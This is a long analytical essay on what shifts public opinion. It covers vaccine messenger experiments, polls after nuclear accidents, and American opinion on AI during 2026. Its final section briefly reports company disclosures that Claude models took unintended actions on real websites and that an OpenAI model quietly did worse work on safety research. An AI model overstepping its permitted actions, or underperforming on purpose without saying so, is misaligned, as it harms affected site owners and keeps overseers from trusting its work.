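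Both experiments measured what people said they would do, but Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured actual vaccinations. They made a 27-second advertisement from news clips of Trump recommending the vaccine and spent almost $100,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 randomly chosen counties with low vaccination rates. About 6 million people saw it. The researchers estimated that the campaign led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each.

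The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 79 and a 95% range from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. Larsen and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.097 from a one-tailed test, which considers only the possibility that the advertisement helped. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.19. When they gave larger counties more weight, the result was not significant even by their own standard. The total also implies one extra vaccination for every 58 viewers, which would be remarkable for a video that only 12% of viewers watched to the end in the average county. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot attribute the effect to the unexpected messenger, because they did not test the same advertisement with anyone else in it.

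Trump's endorsement could also put off other people. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents. In October 2020, when the vaccine was still hypothetical, telling people that Trump had endorsed it cut the share who intended to get it by about 9 percentage points overall. Strong Republicans became more willing to get it, but Democrats became less willing. In spring 2021, endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama each lowered intentions among unvaccinated people by about 10 points. In 2022, facts about a booster raised intentions by about 8 points, with similar gains in both parties, though some other factual messages had little effect.

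These results are consistent if a political messenger mainly influences people in his own party. Pink and Robertson tested only Republicans or Trump voters, and YouTube placed Larsen's advertisement most often on the Fox News channel. A message on national television would have reached the other party too. Timing probably matters as well. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* reports mixed results for Trump's endorsement in April 2021 and suggests that opinions had hardened by then.

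Surprise may also matter less than the phrase "unexpected messenger" suggests. Pink and colleagues traced the effect partly to Republicans concluding that their party's politicians wanted them to get vaccinated, which is an ordinary party cue. Trust in the messenger is also a factor. In a survey by Larsen and colleagues in the late summer of 2021, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice on the vaccine. The figure for their own doctor was 23%, down from 35% in the spring. Kahan's quiet route relies on people trusting their doctor, and by then many unvaccinated Republicans did not.

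### A company asking for rules on its own product

Merck's experience is a warning to AI companies, which also propose rules for their own products. When a company asks for a law, people may judge the law by the company. *How Did We Get Here* cites a 2007 Kaiser Family Foundation poll in which some 70% of Americans agreed that drug companies put profits ahead of people. Merck's hidden payments made things worse once reporters found them, and its choice of ally led conservatives to associate the vaccine with their political opponents. Most Americans also distrust the leaders of AI companies.

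Reporters and advocates can increase division over an issue by describing the public as more divided than it is. *The Impact of Ad Hoc Vaccine Risk Communication*, from the Cultural Cognition Project, describes an experiment in which readers who had mostly agreed about childhood vaccines began to divide after seeing a message that linked doubts about vaccines to doubts about climate change and evolution. Calling AI safety a left-wing or right-wing cause might have the same effect. Damage to one proposal need not spread to others, since support for vaccines in general held up in Gollust's experiment. But that experiment was a weak test because it used a single news report, and the real HPV vaccine scare in Denmark did affect uptake of other vaccines.

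Other parts of the comparison do not apply to AI. Merck wanted states to require families to use its vaccine, while an AI company that proposes safety rules is usually asking for limits on itself and its competitors. The company may still profit from those rules, but they would not force anyone to use its product. Parents also had to decide about the vaccine by the time their child reached a certain age, so a scare could show up in vaccination figures within months. People who are unsure who should regulate AI never have to decide, and they have no equivalent of a family doctor to ask. Doctors largely agreed that the HPV vaccine was safe, whereas AI experts disagree about how large the danger is and what to do about it.

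Kahan's preferred route is also mostly unavailable for AI. American legislatures have not given any agency the kind of power over advanced AI that health boards have over school vaccines, so new rules have to be debated in public, where politicians can take sides. That is slower and riskier for anyone who wants the rules, but it lets voters object, which parents had little chance to do with the hepatitis B vaccine.

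## Nuclear power: what accidents did to opinion

A serious accident can reach people who ignore campaigns and party leaders. Pollsters can compare opinion before and after three such accidents at nuclear plants. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, releasing little radiation and killing nobody. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

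### Fifty years of American polls

The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap assembled the early polls in *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994). Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) describes a large majority in favour before Three Mile Island, mixed feelings after it, and a large majority against from Chernobyl onwards. Early support was less solid than this summary suggests. In a 1976 poll by the firm Cambridge Reports, cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 48% wanted more nuclear plants and 31% did not, so about a fifth took neither side.

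The table adds later national polls, some from Bolsen and Cook's *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006*. Where a source doesn't report a "no opinion" figure, the last column shows the share left after the other two.

| Date | Question put to American adults | For | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Build more plants (Cambridge Reports) | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Days after Chernobyl, 1986 | Nuclear generation of electricity (Gallup for Newsweek) | 34% | 49% | 17% |
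| June 1991 | Build more plants (CBS News/New York Times) | 41% | 48% | 11% |
| 1994 | Use nuclear energy for electricity (Gallup) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| March 1999 | Build more plants | 26% | 60% | 14% |
| March 2001 | Use nuclear energy for electricity (Gallup) | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| March 2016 | Use nuclear energy for electricity (Gallup) | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| March 2025 | Use nuclear energy for electricity (Gallup) | 61% | 35% | 4% |

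Some of these differences come from the pollsters. About six weeks after Gallup's 2001 poll, an Associated Press poll on nearly the same question found 50% in support, 30% opposed and 20% who didn't know. Comparing one pollster's results over time is safer. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reported that one person in four had no answer in the Associated Press's 1999 poll, twice the share in 1989. Over that decade, which had no major accident, support fell by 10 points and opposition did not change.

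In Gallup's series on the use of nuclear energy, support peaked at 62% in 2010. It was 57% in early March 2011, days before the tsunami, and 57% again a year later. The steepest fall came without an accident. Common Dreams (2016) reports that support dropped from 51% to 44% in a single year, and from 68% to 53% among Republicans. Gallup attributed this to cheap oil and gas, which made nuclear power seem less necessary. According to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, support had recovered to 55% by 2023 and 61% by March 2025.

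Gallup asked a different question in March 2026, so its latest result doesn't extend the series. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest since Gallup first asked in 2013. Another 26% wanted the same emphasis as now, 25% wanted less, and 3% had no opinion. Democrats and Republicans were 10 points apart, the smallest gap for any of six energy sources. The Pew Research Center found that support for expanding nuclear power had grown by about 15 points in both parties since 2020.

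### Opposition before Three Mile Island

Americans have been warier of a nuclear plant near their home than of nuclear power in general, and opposition to a local plant grew early. Harris polled on the local question in October 1978, five months before Three Mile Island. The other figures come from Gallup, with those from 2001 onwards taken from Gallup (2026).

| Date | For, or not against, a plant in their area | Against | No opinion |
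|---|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | 42% | 45% | 13% |
| October 1978 (Harris) | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| June 1986, after Chernobyl | 23% | 73% | 4% |
| March 2001 | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| March 2007 | 40% | 59% | 2% |
| March 2026 | 45% | 53% | 2% |

Opposition to nuclear power rose 15 points between Gallup's 1976 and 1979 polls, but the Harris poll suggests that about 11 of those points came before the Three Mile Island accident. Harris and Gallup may have worded the question differently, which could account for some of the 11. However, CBS News and the New York Times repeated the Harris question shortly after the accident and found almost no change.

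National support for nuclear power was also falling, but more slowly. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls in Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute, notes that supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the Harris poll in the mid-1970s and by two to one in October 1978. In 1976, California passed a law that blocked new reactors until the federal government found a way to dispose of their waste. Nuclear power was therefore losing support before the accident, and Rosa's account of a public that turned in 1979 is too simple. There is a stronger case that Chernobyl changed opinion, since local opposition rose by another 13 points between 1979 and 1986 and national opinion did not recover for years. But there were no polls on the local question between 1980 and 1986, so it is impossible to tell how much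 of the 13 points Chernobyl caused.

The table also shows that between 1976 and 1986 the share of people with no opinion fell by 9 points, while the share not against a local plant fell by 19. Most of the new opponents had therefore probably accepted the idea of a local plant before.

### Why the Fermi accident caused no alarm

In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the Enrico Fermi reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit, and some of the fuel melted. No radiation reached the public, few people outside the industry noticed, and the reactor ran again in 1970. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 also caused no casualties, but it became one of the biggest news stories of the decade.

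*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, tries to explain the difference. It identifies the frames that television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns had used to interpret nuclear power since 1945. One frame, in which nuclear power meant progress and the peaceful atom was the opposite of the bomb, had almost no competition in the 1950s and 1960s. Someone who thinks this way can see a contained accident as evidence that the safety systems work. No organised group was offering journalists another interpretation of the Fermi accident.

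By 1979, opponents of nuclear power were framing the issue in several ways. Environmentalists argued that solar power and conservation were a better path, which Gamson and Modigliani called the soft paths frame. Consumer campaigners said that companies and captured regulators were hiding the risks, which was the public accountability frame. Others presented nuclear power as too expensive, as a runaway technology that nobody could control, or as a devil's bargain whose benefits would come with terrible harm. After the 1973 oil embargo, supporters also had a new frame, presenting reactors as a route to energy independence. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, reached cinemas twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident.

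After Three Mile Island, supporters of nuclear power could say that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. But the dominant coverage, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, used the public accountability and runaway frames, and *Time* put the plant on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare".

Polls from the time fit the accountability frame better than the runaway frame. Majorities accused Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, of concealing the danger. But in a Harris poll the week after the accident, 67% said nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, compared with 64% six months earlier. People seem to have lost more faith in the operator than in the technology, though the share who called plants "very safe" fell by 5 points.

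The sociologist Allan Mazur argued that opposition to a technology rises and falls with the amount of news about it, almost regardless of its content. This simpler theory would also explain Fermi, since hardly anyone heard about it and hardly anyone was alarmed. But heavy coverage alone evidently did not turn people against nuclear power. The French heard a great deal about Three Mile Island. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that 97% of them knew of the accident and only 13% thought France was immune from one like it. Even so, support for nuclear power rose in France and Sweden while American opposition grew stronger, according to research by James Jasper.

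This supports Gamson and Modigliani's argument but does not prove it. France had begun a huge reactor programme and had little oil or gas of its own, so its public had other reasons to keep supporting nuclear power. Gamson and Modigliani did not claim that news coverage caused opinion to change. They thought journalists and the public influenced each other, which makes it hard to tell whose views changed first.

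### Fukushima in different countries

Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed interviews with 23,331 people in 41 countries, all conducted within a month of the accident. Support for nuclear energy averaged 46.5%, down from the 51% who said they had been in favour before. Support was essentially unchanged in Spain. Where it fell, the drop ranged from 1 point in Colombia to 19 points in Iraq.

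The "before" figure is weak because it relies on people's memories. Interviewers asked people for their current view, then whether they had heard about the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and then for their earlier view. Latré and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the change. They also found a country's distance from Japan, its press freedom and its dependence on nuclear power explained little of the change. Distance mattered only because support fell sharply in Japan's neighbours, such as China (down 14 points) and South Korea (down 12).

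Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions about Nuclear Power around the Globe*, avoided the memory problem by using polls taken before and after each accident. They measured the balance of opinion among people who had one, leaving out the rest. The median country's fall in support after Chernobyl was about twice as large as after Fukushima and three times as large as after Three Mile Island, although the countries with data were different each time. In the 11 countries with polls for both Chernobyl and Fukushima, the falls after the two accidents were strongly correlated (0.84), and Italy had the largest fall both times. Bauer and colleagues attribute the correlation to cultural memory, meaning that a society interprets a new accident through the last one. But 11 countries is a very small sample, and opinion may simply be more volatile in some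 of them.

Only surveys that follow the same people can show whose opinions changed. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, questioned 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the Fukushima accident, and again that October. Acceptance fell moderately, but answers in the three surveys were highly correlated, so those who had liked nuclear power most before the accident generally still liked it most afterwards. Their earlier attitudes also shaped how they interpreted the accident.

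Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, studied Swiss supporters who had become opponents or undecided. They interviewed 561 people about 15 months before the Fukushima accident and 20 months after it. Supporters became opponents mainly because they now saw fewer benefits. People also saw somewhat more risk after the accident, but that did not explain the change. After an accident, people argue about whether their country needs the technology at all, and some who were never very frightened may conclude that it doesn't. This would also explain why American support fell when gas was cheap.

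*Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) found that Swiss opinion of nuclear power became only slightly more favourable between 2012 and 2014, even though within a year newspapers had gone back to discussing its benefits.

Britain and Germany responded differently to the Fukushima accident in 2011. According to Poortinga (2014), British researchers had predicted in 2008 that a major accident anywhere in the world would change support dramatically, because people accepted nuclear power only reluctantly, as a way to limit climate change. Instead, British support dipped in 2011 and soon recovered, and the government approved a new plant at Hinkley Point in 2016. In Germany, Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010. Within days of Fukushima it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and by the summer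 parliament had voted to close all the reactors.

The size of the public's reaction does not explain why German and British policies differed so much. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s, a Green party that had grown partly out of it, and an earlier phase-out law that politicians could return to. In Britain, the two largest parties both supported new reactors. Undecided Germans heard politicians they knew make a familiar case for closing the plants, while British politicians mostly reassured the public.

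### What faded and what lasted

The immediate effect of Three Mile Island on American opinion wore off quickly. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants led by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterwards. By August 1979 they led by 19 points. Opponents led twice in October and November, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters led by 12 points.

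Fading memories may not be the only reason for the recovery. Americans were queuing for petrol in the summer of 1979. In July 1978, 53% thought another severe energy shortage was likely, and 79% did by July 1979, according to Bolsen and Cook's tables. People who feared a shortage had a reason to want more power stations, whatever they thought of the accident.

Chernobyl's effect lasted longer, at least in some countries. Verplanken (1989), *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, followed the same Dutch people until the end of 1987. Their attitudes softened after about five months and then hardened again. They also came to think a catastrophic accident was more likely, and over time they saw fewer benefits in nuclear power. The Dutch election study interviewed voters just before the accident and again after the May 1986 election. Good Authority's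 *Nuclear Accidents and Support for Nuclear Power* reports that voters turned sharply against new plants between the two interviews, and that their opposition lasted about a decade.

In a 1990 review of opinion after Chernobyl, Ortwin Renn concluded that the effect was greatest and lasted longest in countries that received more fallout and where more people had been indifferent to nuclear power beforehand. This suggests that an accident changes opinion more, and for longer, when the public is undecided. The American figures fit this pattern less well, because most of the new opponents of local plants had not been undecided.

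Accidents changed laws and institutions for much longer than they changed opinion. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American safety regulator, required changes to existing reactors and emergency plans for the area around every plant. The emergency plans gave local politicians a way to stop a plant. On Long Island, county and state officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the finished Shoreham plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, and it never went into commercial operation. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, argued that decisions once left to professionals had passed to activist groups, concerned citizens and the media.

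The accident was only part of the cause. Rosa dates the last American reactor order to 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. The new rules raised costs for an industry already in trouble, so it is impossible to say how many more reactors Americans would have built without the accident.

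Germany is a clearer case of a law outlasting the opinion behind it. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said the decision was wrong and 34% said it was right. By then the operators had spent more than a decade preparing to shut down, and the change in opinion came too late to save the plants. Bisconti Research, a polling firm linked to the nuclear industry, similarly reports in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that Americans went on thinking their plants were safe for three years after Fukushima, but that the accident still halted most plans to build new ones.

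### Judging other events

A poll taken in the first weeks after an accident is a poor guide to opinion a year later. American supporters of new plants regained nearly half of their lost lead within nine months. A campaign for a new law has its best chance in those first weeks, but only if it already has a proposal and politicians willing to back it, as the German movement did. Early persuasion therefore has a use that framing experiments would miss, because journalists and party leaders may still remember an argument that most people have forgotten when an event seems to confirm it. The evidence for this is historical, though, and we can't know what would have happened in 1979 without the anti-nuclear movement.

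Opinion can also shift a lot without an event, as it did in 2016. If support for AI regulation rises after an AI incident, the incident may not be the cause, and polls that ask people to remember their earlier views will tend to exaggerate its effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need to have questioned the same people before the incident.

If Renn was right, an AI accident would have its largest and most lasting effect on the questions that now leave a third of Americans undecided, such as who should have the final say on safety. It is much harder to predict which way opinion would move. After Three Mile Island, majorities blamed the company, but the public split on the regulator, with 44% rating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's performance positively and 41% negatively. About one person in three still said they hadn't made up their mind about nuclear power when pollsters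 offered that option.

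## How American opinion on AI moved during 2026

American opinion on AI had already become more negative by the spring of 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% to 55%, while the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34% and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. These are net changes, but they suggest that more than half of the increase in pessimism came from people who had been undecided. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

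Two later episodes help show what else moves opinion. In spring and summer, opposition grew to new data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In September, people at AI companies warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and President Trump called such fears a hoax.

An event's effect on opinion can be measured only if the same pollster asked the same question before and after it. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, but the share of people holding each view depended on the answer options.

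### Opposition to local data centres

Opinion moved furthest on data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked American adults in February–March and again in June–July whether they would oppose or support building new data centres in their area. Opposition rose by 12 points, with a 95% interval of 7 to 17. It rose by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people who answered both times, so the increase was not due to a change in who took the survey.

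| Group | Opposed, Feb–March | Opposed, June–July | In favour, Feb–March | In favour, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 61% | 21% | 14% |
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | 16% | 10% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | 28% | 19% |
| Independents | 51% | 53% | 19% | 14% |
| Heavy users of AI | 48% | 60% | 26% | 17% |
| People who had not used AI that month | 53% | 64% | 18% | 11% |
| Aged 65 and over | 41% | 57% | 33% | 17% |

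Republicans moved slightly more than Democrats, so the gap between the parties narrowed from 18 points to 15. Independents hardly moved, but Annenberg interviewed only about 160 of them each time. All of the increase was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%, while the share "somewhat" opposed slipped from 18% to 16%. Some of the new opponents had been in favour in the spring, and others had answered "neither", a share that fell from 30% to 25%.

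People did not become more negative about AI in general during those four months. The share who thought it would be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes were within the margin of error. Opposition to local data centres grew as much among heavy users of AI as among people who never used it.

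### Power bills and local disputes

In March, Quinnipiac asked people who opposed an AI data centre in their community which of three reasons applied to them, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll didn't offer other reasons, such as distrust of AI companies, so it can't show how many people held them. Among supporters, 77% chose job creation and 53% higher tax revenue.

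A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city. The local utility may have to build power lines or generators to supply it, and may spread part of the cost across all its customers. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a report on a 2025 survey by the University of Chicago's energy institute (EPIC), describes rising energy demand, higher utility costs and worries about reliability in rural areas where companies had built data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes an early 2026 poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

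In the spring, many people, especially older ones, were unsure how AI would affect their utility bills. In Annenberg's survey, 25% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a negative impact on household utility costs and 35% were not sure, compared with 38% and 26% of all adults. Opposition to local data centres then rose by 16 points in that age group, more than in any other. News about bills may have reached older people during those months, but the age groups are too small to show that opposition really rose more among them than among the rest.

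A power bill has some advantages over an ordinary political message because it arrives every month, carries no party label, and is read even by people who don't follow politics. Republicans and Democrats can also oppose the same building for different reasons. In Annenberg's summer wave, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought AI would be bad for the environment, but a conservative who doubts that can still object to paying more for electricity. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC and the Chicago institute in which concern about AI's environmental impact was higher than a year earlier.

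No pollster asked for people's reasons both before and after the 12-point rise, so its link to bills is an inference. Local disputes are another likely cause, because a proposal to build nearby makes people consider a specific site instead of a vague question. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that by late October, politicians had proposed bans on data centres in both Democratic-majority and Republican-majority states, but only New York had passed a moratorium. Public opinion may have influenced these measures as much as they influenced it.

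Question wording also matters a lot here. In the third week of March, Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Annenberg, which was finishing its own interviews at the time, found 49% opposed, probably because it offered a "neither" option. Comparing Quinnipiac's March figure with Annenberg's summer one would make opposition appear to have fallen.

The shift is also weak evidence of what people think about preventing severe harm from AI. A family worried about its electricity bill has no particular reason to favour testing whether AI models can help make weapons, and a cheaper power contract might fully resolve its concern.

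### The September warnings and Trump's reply

In early September, people working at AI companies warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of the companies then called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Executives don't usually ask the government to restrain their own industry, so they were unexpected messengers, like the experts who swapped sides in the vaccine experiments. But most Americans distrust these leaders, which may have limited the effect.

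Trump replied on 14 September with a series of posts, described in Basu (2026), *I am the Hoax Buster*. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stoking panic. He listed fears about AI with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. He asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, and argued that slowing down would waste the American lead over China. The same day he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that robots would not take over.

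The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already described alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded network that included former Biden officials. But more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously, and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, was among the most vocal supporters of state regulation. Republican voters therefore heard disagreement within their own party, which was much less common on climate change once the parties had divided over it.

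### Whether Republicans followed Trump

*Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters. The poll ran on 15 and 16 September, starting the day after Trump's posts.

| Likely voters, 15–16 September | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 37% | 4% | 77% | 32% |
| Approve of his handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% | 15% |
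| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 29% | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 55% | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 13% | 3% | 28% | 9% |

Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy about half as often as they approved of his presidency, but only 18% disapproved of it. Another 42% were not sure, the largest undecided share of any party on any question in the poll. Nearly three-quarters wanted safety put first, but they were choosing between two appealing words, with no drawbacks given for either.

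The last two rows may help explain why they didn't follow him, since voters cannot adopt a leader's position unless they know what it is. Barber and Pope told their participants what Trump thought. In real life, a day or two after he wrote that AI needed no control except a strong and smart president, 28% of Republicans believed that he put safety first and another 30% were not sure. Some may have taken his promise that the robots would not take over as reassurance about safety.

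One day is not long for a cue to spread, so later polls matter more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an online poll from 18–21 September, a week after Trump's posts, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between the parties is not clear evidence that the posts had an effect, because Republicans were already clearly less alarmed than Democrats in March. Quinnipiac, using a different question, found then that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, a gap of 21 points. In both polls, Republicans tended to give a milder answer rather than deny that there was a problem. In March, half of them were "somewhat concerned", and only 20% had little concern or none.

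Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the dispute. In its September poll, released on the 30th, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, while 34% expected more good both times. The total barely changed after the warnings and the president's reply, but opposite shifts within the two parties could have cancelled out. If three in ten adults are Republicans and a tenth of Republicans had stopped expecting harm, the national figure would have fallen by three points, and a similar rise among Democrats would have offset the drop.

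Ordinary polls would also miss a modest effect. Each Annenberg wave included slightly more than 500 Republicans, so the margin of error for that group is five or six points, and about eight points for the difference between two separate polls of that size. Republican opposition to data centres moved by 15 points, well beyond that margin, but polls like these could not have shown whether Trump had made one Republican in twenty less worried about AI.

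The polls therefore rule out a large, rapid shift among Republicans but not a small one, and they cannot show what would happen if he repeated the message for a year.

### Two polls that look like a trend

Two widely quoted polls seem to show that 14% of Republicans stopped thinking AI was advancing too fast after Trump's posts, while Democrats' views barely changed. In May, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too fast. Labow reports that in late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly.

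YouGov's next poll undermines that reading. In July, two months before the posts, YouGov reported that 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's September figure. The share among Democrats had also fallen, to 68%, and the overall share from 71% to 63%.

Even YouGov's drop between May and July is probably not real. The May answers add up to 100% but the July answers add up to only 89%, so the table leaves out about one in nine July respondents, who gave no position.

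| YouGov, American adults | May | July, as published | July, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 71% | 63% | 71% |
| About right | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When undecided respondents are excluded, YouGov's two polls match to the nearest percentage point. YouGov seems to have counted undecided people in one month and not in the other, and opinion probably did not change. Only a few per cent of AP-NORC's respondents gave no view, so neither YouGov month is a safe baseline for AP-NORC's September figures. To find out what happened to Republican opinion after 14 September, AP-NORC or YouGov would have to repeat its own question with the same answer options.

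### Falling behind China

Trump's argument about China probably has more influence on voters than his claim that the danger is a hoax. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll published two days after Trump's posts. Sixty-three per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead of other countries.

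Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the 63% as a sign that the public believes what AI leaders say about the danger. The poll cannot show that, because there is no earlier Politico figure to compare it with. Seeing a danger as a real possibility is also a weaker reaction than terror, and many of the same people were unwilling to give up much to prevent it.

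People are much more willing to slow AI development when nobody mentions a rival. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The Politico question emphasised that somebody else might get ahead, and the large majority disappeared. The pollsters and samples differ, so the exact size of the drop means little, but support for a ban on data centres similarly depended on the alternative.

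Competing with China matters less to people when it is one priority among several. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but differed on competition with other countries and on environmental harm.

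Many Republicans may not yet connect AI with an American victory over China. In Annenberg's spring wave, 4% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on competition with China, 40% expected a negative one, and 29% were not sure. Some who expected a negative impact may have meant that AI would make the competition fiercer, and they could still want the United States to win it. Even so, a president who wants his supporters to take national pride in the AI race would have found few who already did in the spring and many without an opinion.

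### What Democratic politicians did

Democrats began the year without a common position on AI, but their likely presidential candidates talked about technology more and more. Mills and Curi describe a study by Upswing of 21 potential contenders for 2028, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The study covered nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 1 January to 15 October. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often.

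The count covers technology in general. The press releases focused mainly on data centres and school phone bans, so the count is better evidence of growing interest in technology as a grievance than of a Democratic campaign for AI safety. Upswing did the count for Reset Tech, a non-profit that campaigns for technology regulation and has an interest in showing that the subject is gaining momentum, but a fourfold increase is still hard to dismiss.

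These politicians were probably following voters. Quinnipiac found that Americans became much more pessimistic about AI between April 2025 and March 2026, and most of the increase in Democratic messages came after that. On climate change, politicians divided before voters did.

Democrats who want stronger AI rules still face the risk that Republican voters will come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, as many seem to have done with climate action. That could happen if the best-known voices on AI over the next two years are candidates for the Democratic nomination, and Trump has already encouraged Republicans to see it that way. It is less likely as long as DeSantis, the Republican lawmakers who took the warnings seriously and the company leaders keep speaking publicly.

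Polls in September differed on whether Democrats had a clear advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave them a significant lead late in the month, but two other polls showed the parties nearly level. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

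### The autumn disclosures of AI incidents

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Such disclosures might move undecided people because they came from the companies themselves and described things that had already happened.

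It is not known whether they did. No pollster appears to have published results for an identically worded question asked both shortly before and after the October disclosure. AP-NORC finished its interviews on 28 September, and Quinnipiac released its poll two days later. Roser's comparison came out on 16 November but used Pew's figures from June.

Quinnipiac's September poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, but people's expectations of harm in their own lives were little different from March. This is only weak evidence about whether the warnings changed opinion, because a person could decide that AI agents are dangerous without expecting one to affect their daily life. Annenberg is best placed to measure any change, because it has already surveyed the same people twice. If the effect of an incident fades as quickly as the first reaction to Three Mile Island did, a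 survey in the spring of 2027 might be too late to detect it.

### Where the parties have moved apart

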